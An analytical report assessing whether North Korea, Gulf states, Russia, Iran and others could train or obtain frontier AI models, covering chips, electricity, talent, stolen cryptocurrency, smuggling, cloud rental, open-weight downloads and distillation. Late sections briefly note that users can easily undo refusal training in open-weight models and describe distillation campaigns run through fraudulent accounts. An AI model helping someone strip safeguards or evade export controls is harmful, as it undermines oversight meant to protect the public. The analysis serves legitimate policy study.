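The best public evidence about North Korea's hardware comes from its own scientific papers. The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state think tank, examined AI papers that North Korean researchers published in international journals between 2023 and 2026. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, summarises the institute's June 2026 report. The papers mention Nvidia's Tesla P100 server chip, its GeForce RTX 2070 gaming graphics card and Qualcomm's Snapdragon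 820 phone processor, all of which date from 2016 to 2018. American export controls forbid their sale to North Korea, and INSS suspects that they arrived through the second-hand market or third countries.

Press accounts disagree about the graphics card. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* says an earlier INSS report, from November 2025, found "RTX 2700" cards. Nvidia has never sold an RTX 2700, but the RTX 2070 exists and fits the dates, so "2700" is almost certainly a mistake.

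The P100 is the most useful of these products for training, but it can do at most 1.87 × 10^13 operations a second at 16-bit precision, about 1/53 of an H100's peak. The Grok 4 example would therefore need about 8.5 million P100s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Utilisation would probably be lower, because a P100 has a fifth of an H100's memory. The model would have to be spread over many more chips, which would sit idle more often while data moves between them. At 33 per cent utilisation, the training run would need about 10 million P100s.

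The press accounts do not give the number of cards in North Korea. INSS concluded that the country has at least laboratory servers and consumer graphics cards, and that the papers show no large AI infrastructure. Scientists name only the equipment they are willing to reveal, and a military laboratory may have something better.

However, North Korea's research topics fit its old hardware. According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), INSS found that North Korean researchers have worked since the late 1990s on lightweight programs that recognise faces, track objects and produce speech using little power and data. Scientists with plenty of modern chips would have less reason to focus on saving power and data.

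North Korea can't make the chips itself either. South Korean politician Chung Dong-young has said that North Korea has three semiconductor plants, which make parts for domestic phones, according to *КНДР работает над аналогом ChatGPT и отправляет ИИ-экспертов в Россию* by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI. Those parts are far simpler than AI processors. Even Huawei, backed by China's whole industry, makes only a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does.

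### Electricity and data

South Korea's statistics office has estimated that North Korea generated roughly 25 TWh of electricity a year in recent years, an average of about 2,850 MW. The 8.5 million P100s alone would draw about 2,100 MW. Epoch AI roughly doubles chip power for Grok 4 to account for servers and switches. Doing the same here gives more than 4,200 MW, which exceeds the whole country's average output.

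Modern chips would need far less power. The example's 160,000 H100s draw about 225 MW with their servers and switches, or 8 per cent of North Korea's average output. Cooling and power conversion raise that to between 9 and 10 per cent. Over 90 days the cluster would use about 580 GWh, a little over 2 per cent of a year's national output.

That would be a heavy burden for a country that is already short of electricity, but its government decides who gets power and could prioritize a cluster. Keeping the supply steady might be harder than providing enough in total. Much of the country's electricity comes from dams, which produce less in dry months, and every interruption would delay training.

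In *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, the Seoul political scientist Kim writes that shortages of electricity, data and advanced chips keep the North from developing cutting-edge models. It seems the government could supply enough electricity for a single training run the size of Grok 4's. Keeping pace with the leading developers would be much harder, because the computing hardware at Colossus 2 alone would use about a third of the country's average electricity output.

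Data is also less of an obstacle than North Korea's isolation suggests. The largest public collections of web text contain around 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. The material for later training is harder to get, because the leading developers don't publish most of their practice problems and graded answers. North Korea could use open-weight models to generate substitutes for some of it.

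### Skilled people with little practice

Choi told the May forum that North Korea has AI specialists, contrary to what outsiders assume. He rates their grasp of mathematics and algorithms highly. In the 1990s North Korean programmers wrote software for the board game Go that won several world championships, and he believes the people who led that work are now in defence science. More recently, students from two Pyongyang universities took the top four places in a contest run by the American company HackerEarth, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. A programmer who studied at one of those universities before defecting told the site, "They have the talent and can develop it."

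The research record is much thinner. *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow* counts 161 AI publications from North Korea between 2017 and 2023, compared with about 860,000 from China and 511,000 from the United States. The researcher who compiled the figures warned that they may understate what the country can do, because they leave out its domestic journals. North Korea would still be far behind if its true total were a hundred times higher, but the number of papers is a crude measure of skill, since a small team can build on everyone else's published work.

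North Korea's lack of experience with big clusters is a more serious problem. A talented programmer can win a contest with a laptop, but keeping 160,000 chips working on one model for three months takes engineers who have seen such systems fail and know how to repair them. North Korea appears to have nowhere for them to learn this. 38 North, quoted in New Atlas, refers to "the lack of any large-scale data centers".

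The regime is trying to fill the gap abroad, although a November 2016 UN Security Council resolution prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with the country. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) used co-authored papers to trace collaborations with foreign scientists. Kim writes that cooperation with China consists mainly of AI research, and that joint projects and researcher exchanges could give North Korea access to Chinese technology with military uses.

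Ties with Russia are growing too. RTVI reports that the head of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute said it sends students, trainees and researchers to several countries, including Russia, and admitted that sanctions are an obstacle. *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in October 2026 to expand these exchanges and opened a Russian-language centre in Pyongyang.

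North Koreans can also gain experience by working remotely for foreign companies. Many of the country's IT workers take such jobs under false identities, mostly to earn money. 38 North describes one who got an interview with an AI organisation and, on the same day, interest from about 20 other companies with jobs in AI development. Some of these workers have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property. North Korea has also reportedly set up new AI research units near the universities that train them, including one under military intelligence called Research Center 227.

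The story of the IT worker comes from one investigator's unpublished notes. An ordinary AI company is unlikely to put a remote contractor in charge of a giant training run, but such jobs could teach many people the routine parts of AI development. North Korea can probably assemble a capable team for a small or medium-sized cluster, but that team would make costly mistakes with a very large one.

### Stolen money

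North Korea's economy seems far too small for this kind of project. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* cites a UN estimate that put the country's gross domestic product at $16.45 billion in 2023. The data centre in the Grok 4 example would cost about $8.5 billion, or about half of that. But the regime has another source of foreign currency.

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the theft took around 20 minutes (*Hackers steal $6.3bn from Binance in record heist blamed on North Korea*, 2026). Two companies that trace cryptocurrency, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, said at once that they were highly confident North Korea was responsible. The FBI has since named a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain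 over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026). North Korea routinely denies carrying out such thefts.

The thieves have lost control of much of the money. A Secret Service official said investigators froze some of it within minutes, according to the US Justice Department statement reprinted in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. By 23 November the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to The Korea Times' *US takes action to recover over $1.1 bil. in cryptocurrency* (2026). That day the Justice Department also asked a court to hand over $1.1 billion of the stolen assets. Investigators had already blocked this sum, according to Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack*, so it is not an additional recovery.

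Binance puts its total loss at $6.34 billion, which leaves about $3.4 billion that the authorities had not reached. Gulf News also reports that the tracing company Elliptic estimates about $2.35 billion remains in wallets linked to the theft. Both figures are upper limits on what the thieves can spend, because they still have to launder the money while investigators watch the accounts.

If North Korea spent all $3.4 billion on a data centre at the price an ordinary buyer pays, it would get about 64,000 H100s, which could do the Grok 4 training run in a little over seven months. With $2.35 billion, it would get about 44,000, and the run would take eleven months. Smuggled chips would cost more, so it would get fewer of them. Still, one theft could have paid for a cluster able to repeat a leading 2025 model's training run within a year, if anyone had been willing to sell the chips.

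Finance.ua, using data from Chainalysis and TRM Labs, puts North Korea's thefts at $1.3 billion in 2024, $2 billion in 2025 and $7.4 billion in 2026. Without the Binance theft, the 2026 total is about $1.1 billion. At $1 billion to $2 billion a year, North Korea would need four to nine years to save for the $8.5 billion site, even if it spent the money on nothing else.

North Korea also has other uses for the money. American officials say that stolen cryptocurrency pays for the country's weapons programme, and 38 North says that the earnings of its IT workers also go to ports and other construction. Poverty alone does not rule out a cluster, but the government would have to put it ahead of these projects.

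### Buying 160,000 chips

Whether North Korea could train a frontier model therefore depends mostly on whether it could get the chips. The strongest evidence that it might is the smuggling of chips into China. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled there. The 160,000 chips in the example are about a quarter of that number, more than half of the low estimate, and a tenth of the high one.

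At eight to a server, 160,000 H100s fill 20,000 servers, which weigh about 2,600 tonnes in total. One cargo ship could carry them, so volume alone would not expose the trade.

But smuggling chips into China is easier than smuggling them on to North Korea would be. The United States wants to stop the trade into China but does not control Chinese ports, and the Chinese government has little reason to turn away chips that its companies want. Chips bound for North Korea would be leaving a country that is short of them. Smugglers would have to pass over wealthy Chinese buyers, and the border authorities would have their own reasons to object. INSS suspected in November 2025 that the cards in the research papers had come through a network centred on China. A few old graphics cards can get through without Beijing noticing or caring, but it would be much more likely to notice and care about a shipment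 equal to a quarter of all the chips smuggled into China.

Once the chips arrived, they would be difficult to hide. A cluster that uses almost a tenth of a country's electricity needs its own heavy power lines and turns nearly all that electricity into heat. Satellites can detect new construction and unusual warmth. The government could put the building underground, but it would still have to get rid of the heat. North Korea did keep a uranium enrichment hall hidden until it chose to show it to American visitors in 2010, but centrifuges use very little power by comparison. Detection would not stop the project by itself, but it would give other governments time to decide what to do and act.

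A small cluster would be much easier to supply, power and hide. If North Korea obtained 1 per cent of the middle estimate for China, it would have 6,600 H100-equivalents. At the large site's cost per chip, they would cost about $350 million, and they would draw about 11 MW with cooling, both of which are within North Korea's reach. In 180 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they could complete about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the training limit that PauseAI proposed.

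Grok 4 took about 12 times as much compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold a year, a half-year training run on 6,600 chips would match Grok 4 if it started about 1.4 years after Grok 4's release. This estimate makes the same generous assumptions as the 1,000-chip example, so a North Korean team would probably take longer. The argument that North Korea can't get the chips is convincing for a frontier cluster but much weaker for a model two or three years behind.

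### Renting instead

A state that can't buy chips could rent them over the internet from a cloud provider. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) named cloud computing as an area where academics and companies risk breaking sanctions. The Korea Times reports that in November 2026 the Justice Department announced the FBI's seizure of cloud-based infrastructure used in a North Korean hacking campaign called FaceStealer. North Korean hackers therefore do use cloud services, but this campaign used fake online meetings to steal cryptocurrency, which takes far less computing than training a large model. The seizure is not evidence that North Korea has trained a model on rented chips.

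Renting 1,000 H100s for 180 days at about $2 an hour each would cost about $8.6 million. The FaceStealer campaign brought in more than $400 million in 18 months, so the rental would take about 2 per cent of its proceeds. Money would be no obstacle to a run of this size, and the main protection would be providers checking who their customers are.

North Korea could still afford a full-scale run. At the same rate, the run in the Grok 4 example would cost about $700 million, less than a third of the $2.35 billion that Elliptic traced. But it would require 160,000 H100s for three months, about a quarter of what SpaceX's whole AI division was using in December 2025. Few companies could fill such an order, and any that could would recognize it as unusual. The provider would also keep control of the machines, and could cut off the customer partway through the run if it or its government discovered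 who was paying.

### Whose consent it would need

If North Korea can't build the chips, hide a large delivery or rent a large cluster unnoticed, it would need help from a government willing to break sanctions. China and Russia are the obvious candidates.

Russia has been more willing to help. Kim cites a finding by a multinational sanctions monitoring team that Russia has supplied North Korea with air defence systems and electronic warfare equipment since November 2024. According to RTVI, Park Byung-hwan, a former South Korean diplomat in Moscow, expects Russian mathematicians to be a great help to North Korean AI, but doubts that Russia could supply high-performance processors, because it has to import its own. Russia could train engineers and perhaps offer a site with enough electricity, but North Korea would still have to get the hardware from somewhere else.

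China has far more hardware. If 660,000 smuggled chips make up about a third of its AI compute, it has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, and the example's cluster would take 8 per cent of them. Beijing could spare that many, but Chinese developers trying to catch up with American ones would lose the use of those chips, and Washington would probably tighten its controls. China would also be helping a neighbour it does not fully control build something China might later regret. Giving North Korea fewer chips, or overlooking a few thousand missing ones, would carry less risk and is easier to imagine.

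Chinese help on that scale would only let North Korea repeat a training run from 2025. To take the lead, it would probably need more compute than China's own best companies use, and Beijing would have to allow that.

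## Could other small or sanctioned states train one?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have most of what North Korea lacks, including money, cheap energy and a lawful way to buy Nvidia's best chips. If any small states can train a frontier model, these two should be the first to do it.

### The Gulf clusters

The largest project is a campus near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 GW. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. In August, an executive of Khazna, the data-centre company on the site, said that workers had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and that customers would get capacity this year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, the extent of progress was still unclear and everything after the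 first phase was only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that one gigawatt can run roughly 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At that rate, the first 200 MW would power about 100,000. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so they would equal about 250,000 H100s, enough to do the Grok 4 training run in about two months. The full gigawatt would power the equivalent of about 1.25 million H100s, close to what Anthropic was using in December 2025.

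The UAE would have to build power plants to supply the full 5 GW campus. The National reports that the campus would add a quarter to the country's electricity use, which was 173 TWh in 2025. A $6.1 billion solar and battery project should deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant for data centres is also under construction.

Money is even less of a problem. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, gives $30 billion as the cost of the whole 5 GW. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the same figure for the first gigawatt alone, which is far closer to Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Either way, Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage more than $5 trillion, according to Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite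 War*.

Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, belongs to the Public Investment Fund and, since November, to the oil company Aramco, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain is aiming for 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, but its firm plans are much smaller. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes an agreement for about 27,000 chips totalling 84 MW, or 5 per cent of the 2027 target. An unnamed American customer will use 50 MW of that. Humain needs such tenants to justify the spending, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The chips it rents to them are not available for training a Saudi model.

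### The models so far

Cabral cites the Arabic model Jais and the reasoning model K2 Think as signs that the UAE can compete. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Qatar's Fanar both focus on Arabic.

The UAE's most ambitious attempt, relative to the frontier at the time, was Falcon 180B, which a government institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023. The institute trained the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using chips rented from Amazon. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of common estimates for GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier. Falcon briefly led a ranking of open-weight models.

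Later Gulf models have often started from foreign ones. The first K2 Think, from September 2025, was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and early versions of ALLaM were built on Meta's Llama 2. K2 Think's developers reported mathematics scores rivalling those of much larger models. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon objected that some of the test problems had appeared in its training data and that the comparisons with rivals were unfair. None of these models has come close to the frontier.

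A shortage of experienced people probably explains part of this. Alexander cites an index in which the UAE and Saudi Arabia together have 1.1 per cent of the world's AI workforce. That share is large for their populations, and the UAE attracts many more AI specialists each year. But most of those people build applications, and the few who have managed the largest training runs already have very well-paid jobs.

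### Permission with an expiry date

The Gulf states buy their chips under terms that Washington sets and often changes. A draft agreement from May 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with one-fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). The first licences that autumn went only to American companies such as Oracle, while G42 waited, as Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports.

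In November 2025, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, under security and reporting requirements that it did not publish. Each allowance equals about 87,500 H100s, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in five and a half months if the company used all of the chips for that one job.

In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that the licence exceptions cover only recipients the United States has approved by name, though some newspapers described chips for the UAE as licence-free from then on. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the approved recipients. They include UAE government agencies, among them the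 armed forces, and eight American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 qualify for 270 days, until 6 April 2027, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. Saudi Arabia is not in the favoured country group.

TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and that by February 2026 it was building a system to let American officials check who uses its clusters. Bloomberg has since reported exploratory talks about selling a majority of G42 to American companies. The talks are unconfirmed, but a sale would make the UAE's main AI developer an American company that the US government could regulate.

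The exemption for government agencies is the weakest point in these controls. The April deadline does not apply to those agencies, so the Emirati armed forces could in principle buy their own cluster. Washington could still change the rule once a large order came in.

### What a cut-off would do, and how fast

A state that hosts chips doesn't necessarily control them. If an American company operates the machines, it can close a customer's account from abroad in minutes. PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports* reports that in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, made it a condition of sale that an approved American company run both the data centre and the cloud service.

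The host government could respond by seizing the site. It would then have the chips but not the operator's engineers, and getting a large cluster working again without those engineers could take months.

If G42 owns and runs the chips, those already delivered would keep working after it lost its licence. The first problem would be a shortage of spare parts. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days. At that rate, replacing a chip after every fault would mean replacing about 9 per cent of the cluster's chips a year. Many faults need only a restart, so the real losses would be lower. A state could keep the cluster running for two or three years by taking parts from broken machines.

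Losing Nvidia's software support would cause problems more slowly. Installed programs would keep running, but bugs and security holes would go unfixed, and new training methods may not work on old versions.

The end of new deliveries would do the most damage, although it would take longest to show. If the UAE seized all of Stargate UAE once the full gigawatt was running, it could complete a training run nearly eight times as large as Grok 4's within 90 days. That is the closest any small state could plausibly get to the frontier. But if the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, they reached that size around October 2026, before the site was finished. Growth has probably been slower, which would give the UAE more time, perhaps a year or two, with a competitive amount of compute.

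The UAE would also need another chip supplier, and Chinese companies already want all of Huawei's small output. It relies on the United States for defense as well as chips, since American troops are based near the Stargate site and Iran has been attacking the country.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials are now likely to spread the project's later phases over many sites and are considering underground halls and air defences.

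Spreading the chips out makes them safer but less useful for training. The National notes that large training runs work best when the chips are close together. A scattered campus would be better for serving customers than for training one very large model.

The war may also drive investors away. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the returns on a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. Without the war, the UAE came first and the United States second, mainly because they build fastest. If a long war delays construction by a year and raises costs, the UAE drops to sixth, with returns 7.8 per cent below the American ones. The paper describes its war estimates as highly uncertain. A government that wanted its own frontier model for reasons of power could accept returns that much lower, but most of the partners in the Gulf projects are investing for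 profit.

### Iran and Russia

Iran has affected the AI race more by hitting data centres than by training models. Its best-known public supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 and ran at 0.56 petaflops at the high precision used in scientific computing. A single server with eight H100s can nearly match that. Iran may have bought or smuggled better machines since then. Its published language models have mostly been small adaptations of foreign ones, such as Dorna, which the Iranian company Part built on Meta's Llama 3. Iran generates more than twice as much electricity as the UAE, but it had severe power shortages even before the war.

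Russia is a more serious candidate. In 2021 the search company Yandex had three supercomputers with a total of 3,776 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. The United States and its allies banned sales of such chips to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but some still reached the country. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia in five months. At eight processors per server, that is almost 8,900 chips of roughly H100 class. If one laboratory had them all, it could do about a ninth of the computation in Grok 4's training run in half a year. With compute requirements falling sixfold a year, and on the same generous assumptions as the earlier examples, Russia could have matched Grok 4 with a run of that size started about 15 months after Grok 4's release.

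Sberbank, the state-controlled bank, has gone further than Russia's other developers. In November 2025 it published the weights of a 702-billion-parameter version of its GigaChat model, which it says it trained from scratch. The design follows that of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Other Russian developers have borrowed more directly, with Yandex starting its training of YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and T-Bank also building its T-Pro model on Qwen. In January 2025 President Putin told the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI.

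China could therefore largely determine how fast Russian AI advances by deciding which models to publish and which smuggling routes to tolerate. It can't take back the weights that Russian companies have already downloaded, but a developer that waits for each new Qwen model before improving its own will stay behind Alibaba.

### Switzerland and Mistral

Switzerland faces no sanctions and has some of the world's best technical universities. In September 2025 two of them and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with published weights, code and training data. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The hypothetical state with 1,000 H100s could perform almost exactly that much computation in 180 days.

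On its developers' general language tests, Apertus was about level with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was then more than a year old. The team wanted a lawful, transparent model that covers many languages, not a leading one, and it used only part of the national supercomputer, Alps. Even all of Alps, with about 10,700 H100-class chips, would need nearly four years to repeat Grok 4's training run. Singapore has chosen the cheaper route of adapting foreign models to South-East Asian languages, and its national programme released a version based on Qwen in November 2025.

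The French company Mistral shows what a better-funded effort can do. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from ASML. It can buy Nvidia chips freely and sell across the European Union, and its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Mistral Large 4 a score of 38 on its Intelligence Index in October 2026, compared with 58 for the leading model in late September. Both scores are probably on the same scale, because Artificial Analysis had switched to version 4.3 of the index on 7 September.

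If a state has less money and fewer experts than Mistral, and no legal access to chips, a model it trains from scratch will probably score lower than Mistral's. That makes Mistral a useful benchmark for Iran, Switzerland or Singapore, but some countries could do better. Chinese companies have come much closer to the frontier under export controls, with more engineers and far more chips than Mistral. Mistral trained its previous large model on a modest 3,000 Nvidia H200s. A Gulf state could spend many times as much, and so could Russia if it made AI a priority.

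### Could a laboratory move abroad?

A permissive small state might attract a leading laboratory instead of training its own experts. The people are the easiest part to move, as the example of Nebius shows. Nebius, which plans to rent up to 50 MW from Humain, is what remained of Yandex's Dutch parent company after the sale of its Russian business in 2024. The buyer took the Russian data centres and users, while about 1,300 employees, many of whom had left Russia, stayed with Nebius. Nebius then built an AI cloud business with Nvidia chips, which it could buy because it had moved to a country where the United States allows their sale.

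If OpenAI or Anthropic moved abroad to escape American rules, it would leave behind nearly all its compute, which it rents, mostly from American companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new site in the UAE takes about 22 months from approval to first operation. The July 2026 rule lets American AI companies use chips in the UAE without a licence because their headquarters are in the United States. A laboratory that moved its headquarters to Abu Dhabi would lose the basis for that exemption, and American law would still apply to one that kept its headquarters in the United States.

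The laboratory could copy its weights abroad in hours, but export controls can make that illegal, as the case of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed. The US government can also restrict staff. In October 2022 it barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and several equipment companies withdrew their employees within days. The government has no comparable rule for AI researchers in the Gulf. Congress could also stop the laboratory from selling to American customers, whose payments cover much of its computing costs.

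The home state has the least control over money. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, which over a year comes to less than 1 per cent of Gulf sovereign wealth. Gulf funds already own small stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Alexander quotes a memo in which Amodei told staff that it is "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without Middle Eastern capital.

A company is much more likely to move some of its work abroad than to relocate entirely, and this has begun. Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models, planned to run some of its computing in Saudi Arabia once Washington approved the chips, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. But the company itself stayed in California, subject to state and federal law.

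Some rules would speed up the movement of chips abroad. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $550 million and drops the United States to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A moratorium on new data centres would therefore push chips abroad unless it also restricted exports, as the Sanders bill would. A duty to test models before release gives developers much less reason to move chips, because it applies to them wherever the chips are.

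| State | Chips | Power | Money | Talent | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 in 2025; 1 GW site under construction | 173 TWh a year; new plants on the way | Ample | Growing, mostly from abroad | United States: in minutes where American companies run the machines, over years elsewhere |
| Saudi Arabia | 35,000 GB300s approved for Humain; 84 MW agreement with Nvidia | Over 400 TWh a year | Ample, but Humain wants outside investors | Growing, partly from abroad | United States |
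| Russia | Thousands, many of them old or smuggled | About 1,200 TWh a year | Large economy, strained by war | Strong, but many have left | United States and allies already have; China could stop new models and some smuggling |
| Iran | Very few on public record | About 380 TWh a year, with shortages | Short of foreign currency | Good universities, heavy emigration | United States and allies already have; transit countries could stop smuggling |
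| Switzerland | About 10,700 of H100 class in Alps | About 60 TWh a year | Ample, but a small public programme | Excellent | United States |
| France (Mistral) | Open access; 3,000 H200s for its previous large model | Over 500 TWh a year, mostly nuclear | Billions from private investors | Excellent | United States |

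## What can a state get without training its own model?

A state that cannot train a frontier model can download one that its developer has published, train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, steal a model's weights, or open an account with a commercial service. It can also do several of these at once. North Korea probably built its chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, on a downloaded model.

### Downloading an open-weight model

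Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. One is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. It has about 743 billion parameters and uses 39 billion of them for each token. *GLM-5.3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, explains that the model fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200s or eight H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China. By comparison, the Grok 4 example needed 20,000 servers.

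Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, is almost four times larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to vLLM's *Kimi K3*. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) still recommends eight chips, but they have to be Nvidia B300s or AMD MI355Xs, which are newer and harder for a state under sanctions to get.

North Korea's known hardware is much worse. The P100 cards in its scientists' papers have 16 GB of memory each. It would take about 30 of them just to hold a version of GLM-5.3 compressed to 465 GB, and the model would answer slowly. Smaller models would be easier to run. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

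Chip controls still limit how many copies of a model a state can run. The 6,600 H100s in the earlier smuggling example could run about 400 copies of GLM-5.3, with two eight-chip servers per copy. That would be plenty for a hacking unit, but OpenAI was using more than 250 times as many chips in December 2025.

### How far behind the downloads are

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months.

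The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two Chinese models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

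DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the network test. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI also made little effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* cites Lyptus Research's estimate of a 5.7-month lag, and in October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tests. Z.ai's own results look better. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, but trailed both at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks.

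Public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would raise Epoch AI's estimate of the gap from four months to seven or eight. But private testers often run open models through outside providers, and if those providers serve poorer copies, the private tests will overstate the gap.

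An average lag can also hide a longer lag in the most dangerous skills. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared, and it warned that its July figure doesn't predict how soon open models will match them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit real browser flaws, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

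The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor how people use their copies or ban anyone from using the model. AISI notes that users can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai delayed the model's public release by about two weeks for security checks and at first limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. Z.ai can enforce such limits on its own service but not on copies that other people run.

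### Distillation

American AI companies say distillation has helped their Chinese rivals catch up. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made similar claims in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories (quoted in Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*).

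In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and says the practice has made their development much faster and cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects the accusations.

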